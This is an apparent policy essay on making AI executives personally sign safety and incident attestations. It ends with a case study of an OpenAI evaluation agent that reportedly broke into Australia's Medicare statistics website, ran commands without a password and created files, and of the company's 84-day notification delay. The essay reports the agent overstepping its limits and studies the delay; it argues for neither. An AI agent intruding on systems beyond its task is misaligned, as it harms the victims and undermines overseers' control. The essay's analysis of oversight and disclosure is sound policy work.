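The act of signing would probably have a small benefit, mostly when a decent person is tempted to shade the truth. The finding most likely to apply to AI developers is that specific promises work better than grand ones. It supports separate signed statements about compute, test versions and missing results, instead of a general oath to be truthful about safety.

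### Not knowing, not writing and not testing

Requiring a signature could make an AI company less candid internally. A chief executive who would rather not know about test 9 can ask for shorter briefings, without ordering anyone to hide it. A duty of reasonable inquiry and a second signer would make this harder, but she could still let staff know that she doesn't want to hear more than the form requires.

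Her staff could also become more guarded. Penhale's lawyers might tell researchers to discuss alarming results by phone. This is a serious problem in banking, where the only record of a warning about a loan may be an email that somebody chose to write. AI testing is a little different because testers normally run models on computers that can automatically log every prompt and output, even if nobody writes a memo. A law could require developers to keep those logs and punish anyone who deletes them.

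The logs won't contain a researcher's opinion that a result is frightening, and some of those opinions will disappear from the written record. This is a loss, because an outsider facing millions of pages of logs needs somebody to point out the important pages. Confidential dissents would recover a few of these opinions, and whistleblower protection might recover more.

A developer can also avoid having bad results to disclose by running fewer tests. This objection applies to any disclosure law, whether or not an executive must sign, but personal liability makes it stronger. The usual answer is for the regulator to require a minimum set of tests, which works for dangers somebody has already thought of. But new dangers tend to be found by curious researchers trying things that aren't required, and an executive who fears liability could cut that work without breaking any rule.

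So a regulator should treat exploratory tests more leniently than required ones. An alarming result could justify more questions or a delay, but the regulator should never penalize a developer for reporting it. Penhale would still lose time by looking for problems, and no rule on signatures can entirely prevent that.

### Scapegoats and honest mistakes

Penhale could appoint a well-paid "head of attestation" who has no power, signs whatever he is given, and resigns if a statement turns out to be false. Congress could prevent the crudest version of this by specifying which posts must sign, as it did in 2002 when it required chief executives and finance chiefs to sign.

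Even then, the person who signs may not be the one who knows the truth, as with the Barclays letter. An AI law would therefore need a penalty for anyone who knowingly causes another person to sign a false statement. Without one, a chief executive could give her head of safety misleadingly good results, have him sign the statement, and let him take the blame.

Honest mistakes are harder to deal with because they are likely to outnumber lies. Suppose developers file 1,000 statements, of which 20 contain lies and 100 contain honest mistakes, and investigators detect all of them. If the investigators prove fault in 15% of the lies and wrongly conclude that 5% of the honest mistakes were deliberate, they would punish three liars and five honest people.

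The numbers are invented, but the problem would arise with any realistic numbers in which mistakes far outnumber lies. Punishing honest people is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence, because honesty gives signers little protection if honest signers get into trouble almost as often as liars. Good candidates may refuse the job, and those who take it may sign only statements too vague to be wrong.

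Reserving prison for knowing falsehood would help, as would protecting signers who made reasonable inquiries or promptly corrected a mistake. These protections would let a few liars escape by passing off a lie as a mistake. That seems acceptable, given how new AI testing methods are and how often careful people will get them wrong.

### Founders with billions and signers abroad

A fine large enough to ruin a banker may not deter the founder of an AI company. Suppose Penhale's founder is also its chief executive and owns $10 billion of its shares. If hiding test 9 keeps the share price 1% higher, she gains $100 million. In the example above, the chance that the misstatement would be detected and proved is only 12%, even with both signatures and audits, so she would have to stand to lose more than about $830 million to be deterred. The fines in American state laws on AI are far smaller, and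 the laws impose them on the company rather than on her.

A founder can also lose more than money. A ban from running an AI company might hurt her more than it would a hired manager, who could take her savings and move to another industry. Prison is no easier for a billionaire than for anyone else, but it requires stronger evidence than a civil penalty, so prosecutors are less likely to prove their case. A long ban that a regulator can impose on the balance of probabilities may therefore deter a founder better than a long prison sentence that prosecutors can seldom win.

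Requiring the head of safety to sign too also helps, because he probably doesn't own $10 billion of shares and the founder can't submit the form without his signature. The founder could offer him a share of the gain or threaten his job, but he could report either to an investigator.

The hardest objection to answer is that a signer who lies may be safe from prosecution. Suppose Penhale's attestation went to an international body instead of an American agency. That body would have no police or prisons, and lying to it might not be a crime in the country where she lives. Its member states could agree to make such lies a crime under their own laws and prosecute the cases it referred. But a government might protect its leading AI company, or might itself have wanted the test result kept quiet.

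The body would then have to act against the company, for example by persuading other members to deny it customers or chips. Foreign companies already accept a similar arrangement with the SEC, in which their officers certify reports in exchange for access to American investors. Requiring one signer to live in a cooperative country would be easier to arrange, but might just produce another scapegoat.

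Australia met a mild version of this problem in October 2026, when it wanted answers from OpenAI's chief executive about break-ins at government websites. A Senate inquiry sent written requests to Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to Australian AI inquiry days after Medicare breach*. A separate parliamentary committee held a hearing on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. Kwon was senior enough to answer questions and apologise. But if the inquiry had needed a particular person in California to sign a statement, it would have depended on his goodwill or on American help.

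### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

The most serious of those break-ins is a test of what a signed statement could have achieved. It began early on 19 June, Australian time, when an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from the national health insurance system. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation.

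Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and texts. The agent, which lacked some safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

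OpenAI discovered this in August, while searching old agent runs after its agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the date as 11 August, and the Australian documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by the 12th. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's systems, at an address for public tips about security flaws.

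Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angry about the delay and complained to Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". That may be true, and public evidence shows only that OpenAI told Australia late, not that it said anything false. A penalty for false statements doesn't deter a company from staying silent.

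With a regular attestation, OpenAI might have had to make a statement instead of staying silent. Suppose one of its executives had to sign the sentence "We know of no break-in by our agents that we have not reported to the victim." Whether that would have covered the Medicare case depends entirely on when the executive signed it.

| Date of signing | What OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in | What the signature would have achieved |
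|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Nothing, by its own account | Nothing: the executive would have signed honestly |
| 31 August | The security team had recorded it | A truthful executive would have had to disclose it, provided the security team told her |
| 30 September | It had notified the agency | Nothing: the sentence would have been true of this break-in |

An executive who signed at the end of each quarter would have missed the problem, because OpenAI discovered the break-in and reported it between two signing dates. A better form would require the executive to list every incident during the quarter, with the dates the company discovered it and told the victim. The September statement would then have recorded the month's delay, though only afterwards.

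Australia would have needed a deadline to shorten the delay itself. If OpenAI had been required to notify victims within 72 hours of discovery, it would have written to them by about 15 August. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon told the committee OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the victims, and had since learned that it was better to give partial information. Requiring a signature could lengthen the delay, because an executive who must vouch for every fact in a notice has a personal reason to wait for more facts. The sensible arrangement is a quick first notice that nobody has to certify, followed by a signed report once the company has investigated.

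That signed report would have been useful. Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reported that Australian officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. "We found no evidence of access to patient records" is reassuring only if the company looked in the right places. A signer would have had to list the logs her staff had searched and any that were missing.

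The same applies to what executives told the October hearing. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites, but the company was reviewing tests only as far back as November 2025. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had found no unauthorised activity in Australian government systems, "and we have looked". Both men may well have been right. In signed statements, they would have specified the period and systems covered, so that Australia could judge how far to rely on their findings.

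OpenAI had also published six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September, apparently without mentioning the Medicare break-in, which it had reported to the agency six days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* explains that the company's new framework put cases affecting outsiders on a slower track. An executive could truthfully have certified the six reports as accurate. Only a statement that the list was complete would have required her to include the break-in or disclose that some cases were missing.

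A signed statement would not have prevented the break-in or helped anyone find it sooner. About 54 of the 84 days between the intrusion and the email passed before OpenAI noticed, and better monitoring might have shortened that period. There were further delays on the Australian side, where staff checked the public inbox once a day, the agency initially rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

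Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI hadn't written. The chance of outside detection was close to zero, so a signature could have added very little to the expected penalty for saying nothing. Proof would have been easier than detection, because the security team had recorded the incident.

This makes the penalty for late notice hard to set. Suppose an executive discovers such a break-in and waits a month before deciding whether to report it. If she stays silent, there is a 1% chance that outsiders detect it and, if they do, a 90% chance that they prove it, which would cost her $100 million. Her expected loss from silence is therefore $900,000. If admitting the delay would cost her more than that, a selfish executive would keep quiet.

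Australia is considering a mandatory reporting regime for AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome. The regime's drafters could set a modest penalty for late notice and a far heavier one for concealment. They would also need to give inspectors access to developers' agent logs, because otherwise the heavier penalty would apply mainly to companies whose concealment was reported by a whistleblower.
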